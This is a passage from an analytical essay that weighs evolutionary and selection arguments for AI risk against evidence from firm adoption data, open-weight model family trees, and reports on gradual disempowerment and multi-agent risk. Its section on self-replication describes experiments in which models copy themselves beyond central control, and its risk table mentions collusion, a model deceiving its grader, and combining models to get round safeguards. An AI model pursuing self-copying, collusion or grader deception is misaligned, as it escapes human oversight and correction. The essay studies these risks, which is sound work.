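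|---|---|---|
| Within | Firms present throughout | s′ · (r′ − r) |
| Between | Firms present throughout | (s′ − s) · (r − R) |
| Entry | New firms | s′ · (r′ − R) |
| Exit | Firms that closed | s · (R − r) |

Versions differ in whether they weight the within part by starting or final shares, and some list the overlap between the first two parts separately. With these weights and no entry or exit, the formula is the Price equation again, with the between part as the covariance term and the within part as the transmission term.

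Suppose two firms each have half of a market, and both raise their AI reliance from 20% to 40% while their market shares stay fixed. Average reliance rises by 20 percentage points entirely because of changes within the firms, without any selection among them.

Now suppose one firm relies on AI for 60% of its work and the other for 20%, and neither changes its use. The market moves from 50/50 to 60/40 in favour of the heavier user. The average, weighted by market share, rises from 40% to 44% entirely because of this shift between firms. The heavier user's gain in share adds 0.1 × (60 − 40) = 2 points, and the lighter user's loss adds another 2. If the lighter user had instead closed and a newcomer at 80% had taken over its half of the market, the average would have risen to 70%, with 10 points from exit and 20 from entry.

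The difference matters for AI risk because each firm's managers decide on changes within the firm and can reverse them. If the change comes from shifts in market share and firm closures, cautious managers lose influence as their firms lose customers.

Some kind of selection may still be operating even if a large part of the growth in AI adoption comes from change within firms. If firms adopt AI because they see adopters prospering, selection is acting on business practices, which spread by imitation, much as Lewontin allowed for cultural traits. But that claim needs separate evidence about why firms adopt AI.

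### How many businesses use AI

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2026 range from less than a fifth to nearly nine in ten, depending on when researchers ask, whom they ask and what they count.

The official American figure for business AI use comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a pool of 1.2 million, and each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, tracks the national rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) analyses a supplement in which the bureau asked more detailed questions.

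Ramp, which processes other firms' card payments and bills, tracks which of its customers pay for AI. Its economist publishes the results monthly, most recently in Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several such figures, including one from the consultancy McKinsey.

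| Figures from | Sample | What counts as use | Latest result | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, via Kent Applied | American businesses | Any business function, last two weeks | 24.6%, 21 September to 4 October 2026 | Within, entry and exit, mixed together |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Census supplement | Any business function | 18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employment, November 2025 to January 2026 | Whether users are larger, at one moment |
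| Kharazian | Ramp's customers | A payment for AI that month | 56.8%, October 2026 | Mostly within |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Any current use | 69%, November 2025 to January 2026 | Within, as executives judge it |
| McKinsey, via Benaich | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90%, May to June 2026 | Within at most |

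The Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use, which makes the trend in business adoption hard to read. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to 17.3%. In October 2026, after an executive order, it changed the wording again and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Only the rise from 17.3% to 24.6% was measured with a single broad question.

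The headline Census rate does not measure shifts in market share, because it counts every business once, whatever its size. Turnover among businesses could affect the rate but probably explains little of its recent 7.3-point rise. If a tenth of all businesses closed and were replaced by new ones over that period, turnover alone would produce the rise only if the rate of AI use were 73 percentage points higher among the new businesses than among those that closed.

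Businesses' plans also suggest that most of the change in AI use is within existing firms. TechInformed describes a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared expected with actual use. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. Existing firms' plans roughly predicted the total, which leaves little for new firms and closures to explain. The match could be partly luck, because earlier forecasts were less accurate. In 2023, firms expected the proportion using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

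Weighting by employment accounts for firm size. The supplement's figures imply that businesses using AI had, on average, about twice as many employees as those that didn't. But large firms led in AI use long before chatbots. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) report that fewer than 6% of American firms used any of five AI-related technologies in 2017, and those firms employed about 18% of workers. Users were then more than three times the size of non-users. The two surveys asked about different technologies, so the fall in this ratio may mean little. Users' larger size also doesn't prove that AI made them large.

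Ramp (2025) conceded that firms that choose its software are already more likely to adopt AI, though it pointed out that its figures miss free tools and employees' personal accounts. Its *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* put adoption at 50.4% in March 2026, alongside a government estimate of 18.9%. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) repeats Ramp's finding as more than half of "all businesses" paying for AI, but the figure covers only Ramp's customers. The sample has also grown from over 30,000 businesses in 2025 to more than 85,000, so part of any change in the rate may come from new customers joining Ramp, which is different from new firms entering a market.

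A yes-or-no measure also counts all adopters equally, however much they rely on AI. In October 2026 the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was $10,200. Selection for reliance on AI would have to favour firms close to that top 1%, since nearly all the others have bought little more than a subscription.

The Anthropic Economic Index comes closer to measuring what AI does. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled Claude conversations and API use, and classified what each conversation produced. These data can show tasks moving to AI, which counts as change within firms. The index does not track the market shares of Claude's users, so it cannot show whether they are displacing competitors.

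### What firms say AI has done for them

Nine in ten executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. If AI gave its users a big advantage, executives should have noticed. Tabarrok reports that in 95.7% of answers to the Census Bureau's latest supplement, businesses said AI had not changed their total employment. In 2.3% they reported an increase, and in 2.0% a decrease.

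The executives did expect more from the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise their firm's productivity by 1.4% and its output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. These effects are small for a selection argument. If AI-reliant firms held half of a market and grew 0.8% more than their rivals every three years, they would need about 150 years to reach 60%. A few firms may have much larger gains than the average, and the executives could be underestimating AI. But a manager who expects an extra 0.8% in three years probably does not expect rivals to drive the firm out of business soon.

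Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. These are all changes within firms, and interviewing only Anthropic's current customers leaves out companies that closed or gave up on Claude.

### Whether adopters grow faster

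Several studies find that adopters grow faster than other firms, but better firms tend to adopt earlier, so the growth may have another cause.

McElheran and colleagues linked a 2018 survey to records of employment and revenue. Startups that used AI were more likely to have venture capital, educated and experienced leaders, and strategies aimed at growth. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the association between AI use and revenue growth weakened but did not disappear. It also held for later revenue growth in a broader sample that included older firms. The researchers could adjust only for advantages recorded in the survey, and they did not try to establish causality.

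The most detailed recent evidence comes from Ramp's customers. In *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) combined payments with employment histories for 21,559 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They classed the top third of adopters, by early AI spending per employee, as high spenders and the rest as low spenders. High spenders averaged about $34 per employee per month and low spenders about $3.

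Firms that adopted AI were already growing faster before they adopted it. In the year before adoption, the median adopter's headcount grew by 6.0%, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted. Adopters were also more likely to have venture capital (34% against 9.5%). In a letter about the study, *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, Kharazian (2026) adds that a firm's source of funding predicts AI adoption better than its sector does.

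One could easily mistake this existing growth for an effect of AI. Eventual adopters employed about a third of the workers in the sample. If they had all grown at 6.0% and the others at 1.6%, their share of employment would have risen by about one percentage point a year before any of them adopted AI.

Kharazian and colleagues compared each group of new adopters with firms at the same spending level that had not yet adopted AI but later would. This removes much of the difference between firms that want AI and firms that don't. Over the two years after adoption, headcount at high spenders averaged 10.2% higher than expected from the comparison firms. Low spenders, who made up 70% of adopters, showed no significant change.

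The comparison works only if early and late adopters would otherwise have grown in parallel. The researchers checked this by looking for differences in the months before adoption. They found none in 11 tests for low spenders, but found differences in 3 of 11 tests for high spenders, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. The assumption is therefore weakest for high spenders, the group that shows the effect.

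The timing of fundraising could also bias the estimate. A startup that has just raised money may buy AI tools and start recruiting in the same few months, while later adopters may not have raised theirs yet. The estimated effect rose from about 7% after six months to 32% after eighteen. Kharazian and colleagues interpret this as firms learning to use AI, but a funded expansion could produce the same increase.

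Even if AI caused all of the growth, little market share would have moved between firms. High spenders averaged 27 employees before adoption, and together they employed only about 1.8% of the workers in the sample. If they grew by 10.2% while all other firms stayed the same size, their share of employment would rise to 2.0%. Growth like that could still transform a market if it continued for many years, but so far the between-firm effect is small.

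The same paper describes two earlier attempts to measure AI investment. Babina and colleagues (2024) used the share of employees with AI skills on their résumés and found that firms investing in AI grew faster in sales and employment. Hampole and colleagues (2025) built a measure of exposure to AI from patents and tried to isolate its effect using firms' historical recruiting ties to universities. Such ties can make AI easier to adopt for reasons unrelated to how well a firm is doing at the time. This method addresses the problem of early adopters better than controlling for a list of known advantages, provided the universities did not help the firms in other ways.

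The largest companies show less sign of an advantage. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that deep adoption rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025, with no significant association between adoption and revenue per employee. Some of its estimates compare each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in quality between companies. However, revenue per employee does not measure market share, and a modest effect is hard to detect with so few deep adopters. The study also finds that investors seem to have rewarded deep adoption more in the technology sector than elsewhere. Firms can multiply through funding, so technology firms might face selection for AI use even without higher productivity.

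The cause of the growth matters more to AI risk than to the accounting. If venture capital produces both fast growth and AI use, average AI reliance rises as the funded firms expand, and the between-firm part of that rise is positive. But in that case, a firm that kept the funding and refused AI would lose nothing. The selection arguments of Critch and Hendrycks depend on the stronger claim that firms lose business by refusing AI.

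### Headcount, survival and market share

Headcount is also an awkward measure of success for this argument. A firm that doubled its sales while halving its staff would appear to have shrunk, even though it is the sort of firm that the production web describes. Earlier work by Stevens (2026), summarised by Kharazian and colleagues, found that firms spending heavily on online freelancers later bought more AI and cut their freelance spending. Each dollar cut from freelance spending was associated with about three cents more spent on AI. That replacement would not show up in headcount, because freelancers are not on the payroll.

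But the growth in headcount also counts against the risk argument. If the fastest-growing users of AI are hiring more people, including 12% more at entry level, selection among firms does not yet favour those that do without people. This could change if AI became able to do whole jobs.

The evidence is weakest on firm survival. Kharazian and colleagues used only months in which a firm still had at least five employees and spent at least $5,000 through Ramp, so firms that failed dropped out of the estimate. If adopting AI is risky, leaving out the failures makes it look more reliably beneficial than it is. For example, if 100 firms of equal size adopt AI, 20 close and the other 80 grow by 25%, total employment is unchanged, but a study of the survivors would report 25% growth.

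The Census records that McElheran and colleagues used follow firms from founding to closure. If linked to the newer questions on AI, records like these could in principle supply all four parts of the decomposition. Private suppliers have not provided equivalent data. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), based on organisations' use of ChatGPT, suggests that AI's spread may at first reinforce existing differences between firms, but leaves the link to longer-run performance for future research.

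Evidence on market power suggests that the gains may go to the makers of AI instead of its users. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, includes an OECD study of company data from several countries. The OECD found no association between adoption of non-generative AI and rising market power. But where a few firms held most AI patents, sales were more concentrated and markups (the margins of price over cost) grew faster. These findings are correlations, and they exclude the chatbots and coding agents that most firms have bought since 2022.

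The companies that sell AI also change position quickly. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, which had once been well ahead. The percentage paying SpaceX's AI division rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in one month. These figures are not market shares, because a business can pay several suppliers, but the changes are much larger than any in the data on businesses that use AI. On present evidence, selection among AI products is easier to detect than selection among the businesses that buy them.

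### What the risk writers had to go on

Critch and Hendrycks relied on hypothetical companies. In 2021 there was little else to cite, because the first large American survey of business AI use covered 2017, when few firms used AI and most of the technology could not manage a company. Both assumed that firms that held back on AI would lose, without using data on firms to show it.

Business use of AI was too low to have prompted either of them. Six months after Hendrycks's paper came out, fewer than 4% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The expectation that businesses would adopt AI could have prompted them, and their arguments depend on that expectation, since a company cannot hand control to systems it does not use. The argument that economies will stop needing people also depends on it.

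Later data have confirmed the expected adoption of AI, but not the displacement of firms that was supposed to follow. Most adoption so far looks like change within existing firms. The best evidence that heavy users of AI grow faster than other firms comes from a small group of unusually well-funded companies, and it excludes those that failed.

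## Open-weight models and their descendants

The developer of a closed model controls how it is copied. OpenAI could withdraw a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users within days because it decided which version ChatGPT ran. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up this control because nobody can recall the copies.

Open-weight models weaken one of the main objections to selection arguments, which is that a developer who corrects every new model can cancel whatever selection has added. The developer of an open-weight model can correct only its own next release, while other people's versions keep spreading. Open weights also make selection arguments easier to test, because many people who alter a model publicly record which one they started from.

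### From LLaMA to Kimi

Google published the weights of its language model BERT in 2018, and OpenAI published those of the full GPT-2 in 2019. Publishing weights became much more prominent in 2023, partly because of a leak. On 24 February Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. In mid-March a Stanford group presented Alpaca, made by training the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Alpaca therefore inherited its parameters from Meta's model and much of its behaviour from OpenAI's. In July Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

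Chinese companies took over the lead in open-weight models in 2025 and 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long before each major open model's weights came out a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. This lag did not decline steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

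On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed models. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla and Epoch AI both estimate the gap at about four months, at least for Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The true gap may be larger because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

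Open models have also become more useful for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for anything of economic value, which is probably somewhat exaggerated. But they think Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

Publishing a model's weights lets it spread faster than its developer can find the capacity to run it, because other organisations can run copies on their own computers. Moonshot, for example, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*. The company still planned to publish the weights a week later, so that others could host and modify the model.

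### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how open models descend from one another. The researchers collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. People who upload a modified model can name the model they started from, and the researchers used these entries to draw family trees.

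Besides a fine-tune, a child model can be an adapter, which is a small trainable module added to an unchanged parent. It can also be a quantised copy, which stores the parent's parameters less precisely to save memory, or a merge, which combines the parameters of several parents.

One of the smaller trees starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's original, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, were used to make further models, yet the family reached five generations. Elsewhere on the site, some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

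To measure heredity, Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of the models, not their parameters or behaviour. Each model has a short structured record of details such as its licence, task, languages and software, and about two-thirds also have a "model card", a longer document about the model's uses and limits. The researchers scored two records as similar if they shared many terms, and gave rare terms more weight. They limited this comparison to fine-tunes, because other models are seldom derived from adapters or quantised copies.

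Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. But siblings were more alike, on average, than a parent and its child, whereas random mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child changes 15 of them at random. Parent and child would share 85 traits, but two siblings would share only about 72, because their changes are independent. If every child changes the same 15 traits in the same way, the siblings share all 100. Laufer and colleagues concluded that mutations on Hugging Face are frequent and tend to go in the same direction.

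Sibling models may resemble each other partly because of how people keep the records. Two siblings' entries can both name the same parent and fine-tuning software, while the parent's entry would name neither. The drift in individual traits is easier to interpret.

| Trait | Change from parent to child | Direction of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Differs in 15% of cases | From commercial or restrictive licences to permissive ones and ones that require derivatives to stay open |
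| Task | Differs in 23% of cases | From basic text and speech processing, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning |
| Language | Parents with large families tend to list many languages, and children one or a few | Towards English only |
| Model card | The child's card is about half as long on average | Towards templates; about 30% of derivative models have cards with an "automatically generated" label |

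The drift in licences is surprising because some of the changes may break the parent model's terms. The licence for Google's Gemma models prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. Yet Gemma descendants with a different licence most often had Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions. Descendants therefore do not reliably keep the conditions that a developer attaches to a model.

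Laufer and colleagues suggest that the drifts reflect environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products and developers' preference for openness. But the drifts are changes between parent and child, so in the Price equation they count as transmission, not selection. A trait can spread this way even if every model has the same number of children. If all models started with restrictive licences and 15% of children switched to permissive ones in each generation, 56% would be permissive after five generations without any selection.

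The traits are also quite different from those that worry writers on AI risk. A fine-tune whose record lists only English may still produce French text, and the record would not show whether the model flatters or deceives people.

### Unequal families

Two follow-up studies in 2026 examined which models have descendants. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used records of 2.56 million models from February 2026 to build a network of about 685,000 related ones. Most models had few or no children, and a small minority had a very large share of them. Among models with at least five children, the numbers roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1.92. At that exponent, models with at least 50 children would be only about eight times as rare as models with at least five, so a few enormous families are expected.

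Wei and colleagues also examined whether children displace their parents. For each model that had both a parent and descendants, they counted the new models that appeared in the next 90 days. Let X be the number that built on the model but not its parent, Z the number that built on the parent but not the model, and Y the number that built on both. Their index is

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

The measure runs from −1, if everyone stays with the parent, to 1, if everyone moves to the child. With X = 3, Z = 2 and Y = 1, it is about 0.17. Across 29,286 models, the average was −0.53, with the largest cluster near −1. People usually went back to the parent, which limits how far selection can build up changes over generations.

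The other study, Cebrian's *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026), followed a single trait, the ability to process images as well as text. It used the data that Laufer and colleagues had collected and classified models by the task listed in their records. Of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-generating models, only 50 (0.2%) were vision-language models, compared with 66% of the fine-tunes of vision-language models. The ability therefore spread mainly within families that already had it.

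About 60% of vision-language models had no recorded parent. One document-reading model from the Korean company Naver accounted for 28% of the fine-tuning links between vision-language models, and the top three parents for 49%. Cebrian compares this to the founder effect in biology, in which a few early arrivals shape a whole population. The founders' other traits can become common just because they came along with a useful ability.

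### Whether the trees show selection

The Hugging Face trees loosely meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, since models vary, children resemble their parents, and some models have far more children than others. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that whole trained models can meet the conditions. It assumes that new models inherit a lot of structure from their parents and that people's uses of models stay roughly stable for a while. The second assumption is doubtful when a new leading model appears every few months.

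It is harder to show that a heritable trait brings a model more descendants, and Laufer and colleagues did not test this. A model may have many children because it came out early, its developer is famous, or Hugging Face ranked it highly. Success also depends on how it is measured. In their data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most children.

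The mutation rates suggest how strong selection would have to be. Licences pass to 85% of children on average. A rare trait inherited at that rate can spread by selection alone only if models with it have at least 18% more children than average (1/0.85 ≈ 1.18). An advantage that large is plausible when family sizes are so unequal, but it would have to persist across generations, and most children of successful models have no children themselves.

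The records also omit much of the inheritance. The site usually lists a company's next base model as the start of a new family, even if the company reused its earlier data and methods, and the record for a model trained on a closed model's answers may not list the closed model as a parent. The most important line of descent may therefore run through each developer's own successive models, which these trees do not connect.

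Researchers are working on better records of model ancestry and better theory about it. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tests a method for identifying which models descend from which, using 176 models in 16 families, though it checks the results against the ancestry that uploaders declared. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) offers a population-genetic framework for successive generations of models. Merges resemble sexual reproduction because they can combine changes from separate lines, but they made up only about 2% of the network that Wei and colleagues built.

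### Many breeders

People choose nearly all the parent models on Hugging Face, as in a breeder scenario, but nobody controls the population as a whole. Each person picks a model for a particular job, and any change in the population is a by-product. Darwin noticed the same thing among people who bred from their best animals without meaning to change the breed, and called it unconscious selection. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the reproduction of AI models as "semi-directed", with markets and institutions doing the selecting.

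Selection among open-weight models resembles breeding by many people more than open competition, because a model that nobody wants leaves no descendants. Control is also more concentrated than one would expect from the number of uploaders. In the network that Wei and colleagues built, 44% of models belonged to one connected group, which had grown around a fairly small set of widely reused models such as BERT, GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen. The developers of popular base models decide much of what later models inherit, so they can do a lot to keep a bad trait out of the population, though they can do little to remove one after release.

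Human choice would matter less if models could spread by themselves. Tests in 2026, including work by Palisade Research that Landymore described in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, showed that AI models could copy themselves to other machines. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026), assessed how close small models were to doing this outside data centres. A small model would need to complete the whole process reliably without help. Existing small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Only one of the open-weight models the researchers tested, a larger one, completed the whole process, and it did so under simplified conditions.

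Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. A self-copying small model might take days to double its numbers, but it would be hard to stop because there would be no central place to shut it down.

Critics think the experiments do not support this warning. The software executive Gregory Kurtzer, quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026), objected that the researchers had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that conditions were easier than in the real world and called their success rate an upper bound. The tests are better evidence that models are acquiring the necessary skills than that any model could survive for long outside human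 control.

Open weights make self-replication easier because anyone can download them. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, copying the model to other computers, and remaining there. Self-copying alone would not be enough for evolution, because selection requires differences between copies. If the copies came to differ in ways that affected how well they spread, the result would be an ecosystem scenario.

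### Open weights and the writing of 2023

Hendrycks was looking up sources for his paper more than two months before Meta announced LLaMA, so LLaMA cannot have prompted it. He could have taken the leak of LLaMA's weights into account before he published in late March 2023, but his argument does not depend on it. Companies, armies and private users can adapt closed models to their own purposes, and the firms in his main story could rent all their agents from developers who never publish weights.

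Other work from 2023 did not depend on open weights either. Assadi's main examples came from older writing about digital minds and space colonies, and the machines in Ely and Szentes's model build their own successors. If open weights had been enough to revive selection arguments, that might have happened sooner, since the weights of BERT and GPT-2 were available by the end of 2019.

Open-weight models seem to have become important to selection arguments only after those arguments had revived. The arguments had been back in circulation for at least two years when Laufer and colleagues published their family trees of models in August 2025, and the follow-ups came in 2026. These researchers were studying how people develop and share models, not testing a theory of catastrophe. Open weights may still have helped keep selection arguments in circulation, because they gave researchers hundreds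 of thousands of recorded parent and child models to study.

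## Two reports of early 2025 and the groups behind them

Two long reports had already included selection in broader accounts of AI risk by the time Laufer and colleagues published their family trees of open models. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, came out in January 2025 and later became a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It describes how people could gradually lose influence over society without any AI seizing power. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, catalogues what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, published it in February 2025.

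### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, whatever its leaders care about. Firms need workers and customers, and ideas need human minds to spread.

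The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there, and AI could remove it. Selection matters more to some of the argument's six claims than to others.

| Claim | Where selection comes in |
|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought | In culture, ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out |
| As AI takes over that work, people lose influence | Firms and states that hold out fall behind |
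| The systems drift away from what people want | Mainly in culture, where ideas could spread through AIs |
| AIs follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people did | Whoever follows the incentives gains resources |
| Trouble in one system spreads to the others | Not needed |
| People can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable to support themselves | Not needed |

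In the economy, replacing workers with AI makes further replacement easier. A company can add AI workers by renting more computers, while raising and training a person takes decades. Once people expect AI to master a skill, they also have less reason to learn it themselves.

People could lose influence while growing richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of income that reaches people, rather than automated businesses that reinvest it, falls from 100% to 20%. People would be twice as rich, but they would direct only a fifth of all spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If people's share fell to 5% instead, they would be half as rich as before, and the disempowerment would be absolute.

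Political scientists have long made a similar point about states that rely on oil revenue. A government that needs few taxpayers tends to be less answerable to its citizens, and one that taxed AI companies and used AI soldiers and officials would need citizens even less.

The selection argument is most explicit in the part about culture. Ideas vary, people copy them, and some spread further than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. Until now every idea has had to pass through human minds, which limits how harmful a successful idea can be. AI systems can now write, choose and pass on material, including to one another. An idea that spreads well among AIs could therefore last even if it didn't benefit its human followers.

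Selection has a different role in the economic part, where it makes the slide harder to reverse but isn't needed to start it. If every firm replaced half its staff with AI in the same year, workers would lose wages and bargaining power and the government would collect less income tax, even though no firm had gained on another. A country that disliked the result could tax AI or protect human jobs. But if countries and firms that hold out lose ground to others, each waits for the rest to act first, even when most people want to turn back.

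The data on business adoption fit this argument better than they fit Critch's and Hendrycks's stories, because gradual disempowerment can start with changes inside existing firms. But few businesses report any effect on employment so far, so the replacement of workers that the argument depends on has hardly begun.

In their conclusion, Kulveit and colleagues describe a risk from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". They use "evolution" in the everyday sense of gradual change, and most of their argument depends only on that sense.

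### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Christiano's objection to Critch applies here too. If people had AIs that truly served them, those AIs would warn them that they were losing influence and help them keep it. One reply is that an AI can serve its owner faithfully and still make everyone worse off. For example, an honest adviser to a company may correctly recommend replacing the staff before a competitor does. Hammond and colleagues go further and argue that capable, aligned agents with almost identical goals can still produce disastrous results together.

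They also accept that AIs could help people escape such traps by finding compromises, mediating disputes and checking that everyone keeps to an agreement. The dispute is therefore about whether AI will improve cooperation faster than it intensifies competition. Christiano's objection is strong if AI makes agreements much easier to reach, but weak if AIs only advise people on how to win.

A related objection is that people will own the machines. If AI makes the economy ten times larger, shareholders and pension funds will receive the profits, which voters can tax. The fifth claim offers a reply: ownership depends on courts and governments, which may also come to need people less. But citizens who still control their governments when wages start to fall could secure a share of the profits before they lose that control. The reply therefore works only if people's political influence weakens about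 as early as their economic influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the new gradual scenarios for all assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This is a fair point, because mass unemployment would probably cause unrest and new laws, and customers without wages would buy less. Automated firms could make up for the missing customers by selling to one another, as Critch's production web suggests. The political reaction is harder to explain away, because falling wages are easy to notice and a slow decline leaves time to respond.

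Some later writers have kept the conclusion but dropped the selection argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a chain of events in which AI becomes capable, businesses use it widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. This chain does not depend on some firms outgrowing others. The remedies are therefore ordinary, mostly managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can meet their needs.

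### A catalogue of multi-agent risks

Hammond and colleagues try to avoid speculation and illustrate most of the risks they describe with experiments or real events. They distinguish three failure modes, based on the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate, and seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure modes** | | |
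| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions | Two driving models, one trained on American rules and one on Indian rules, failed to clear a path for an ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations |
| Conflict | Agents with partly different goals end up worse off than necessary | Even the best language models kept a shared resource, such as a fishery, from collapsing only 54% of the time |
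| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Pricing algorithms raised profit margins by 28% in German petrol markets with two competitors |
| **Risk factors** | | |
| Information asymmetries | Agents hide information or lack it | Trading agents learn to manipulate a market |
| Network effects | Small changes spread through a network | Facts disappeared as a model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles |
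| Selection pressures | Training or people's choices favour harmful behaviour | Some models became less cooperative over generations of a repeated game |
| Destabilising dynamics | Systems react to one another in runaway loops | The stock market "flash crash" of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or carry out rigid threats | Automated nuclear retaliation |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Someone combines several safe models to get round their safeguards |
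| Multi-agent security | Agents attack or corrupt one another | A model tricks the model that grades it |

Better AI will not affect all these risks in the same way. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to solve many cases of miscoordination, and the driving test used GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025. More capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse, because those problems come from the agents' goals.

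The chapter on selection defines selection pressures as forces that determine "which characteristics and behaviours thrive and which get discarded over time". It identifies gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a single model's parameters during training, as the most important one today. It adds that selection among models, through developers and users dropping some and copying others, "could become more relevant in future".

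It also compares gradient descent to the growth of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to natural selection. This comparison suits selection arguments better, but it fits poorly with a definition that counts gradient descent as the main selection pressure.

A footnote distinguishes selection from competition, which can exist even when nobody can adapt. Two shops may compete for the same customers with products that never change, but selection begins when one product gets copied more than the other.

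According to Hammond and colleagues, harmful traits could spread in three ways:

- Competition may favour vengefulness, aggression or deceit, especially if developers reward agents for beating others instead of doing well in absolute terms. Here they cite Hendrycks's 2023 paper and Ely and Szentes's model.
- Models may pick up harmful tendencies from human data, such as the mistaken belief that one side's gain is always the other's loss.
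- Agents that keep exploiting each other's weaknesses may develop abilities that nobody planned. In one experiment, simple agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use tools.

The second of these hardly belongs in the catalogue, because Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in much the same way with one AI, and a single model can learn a bias from human text.

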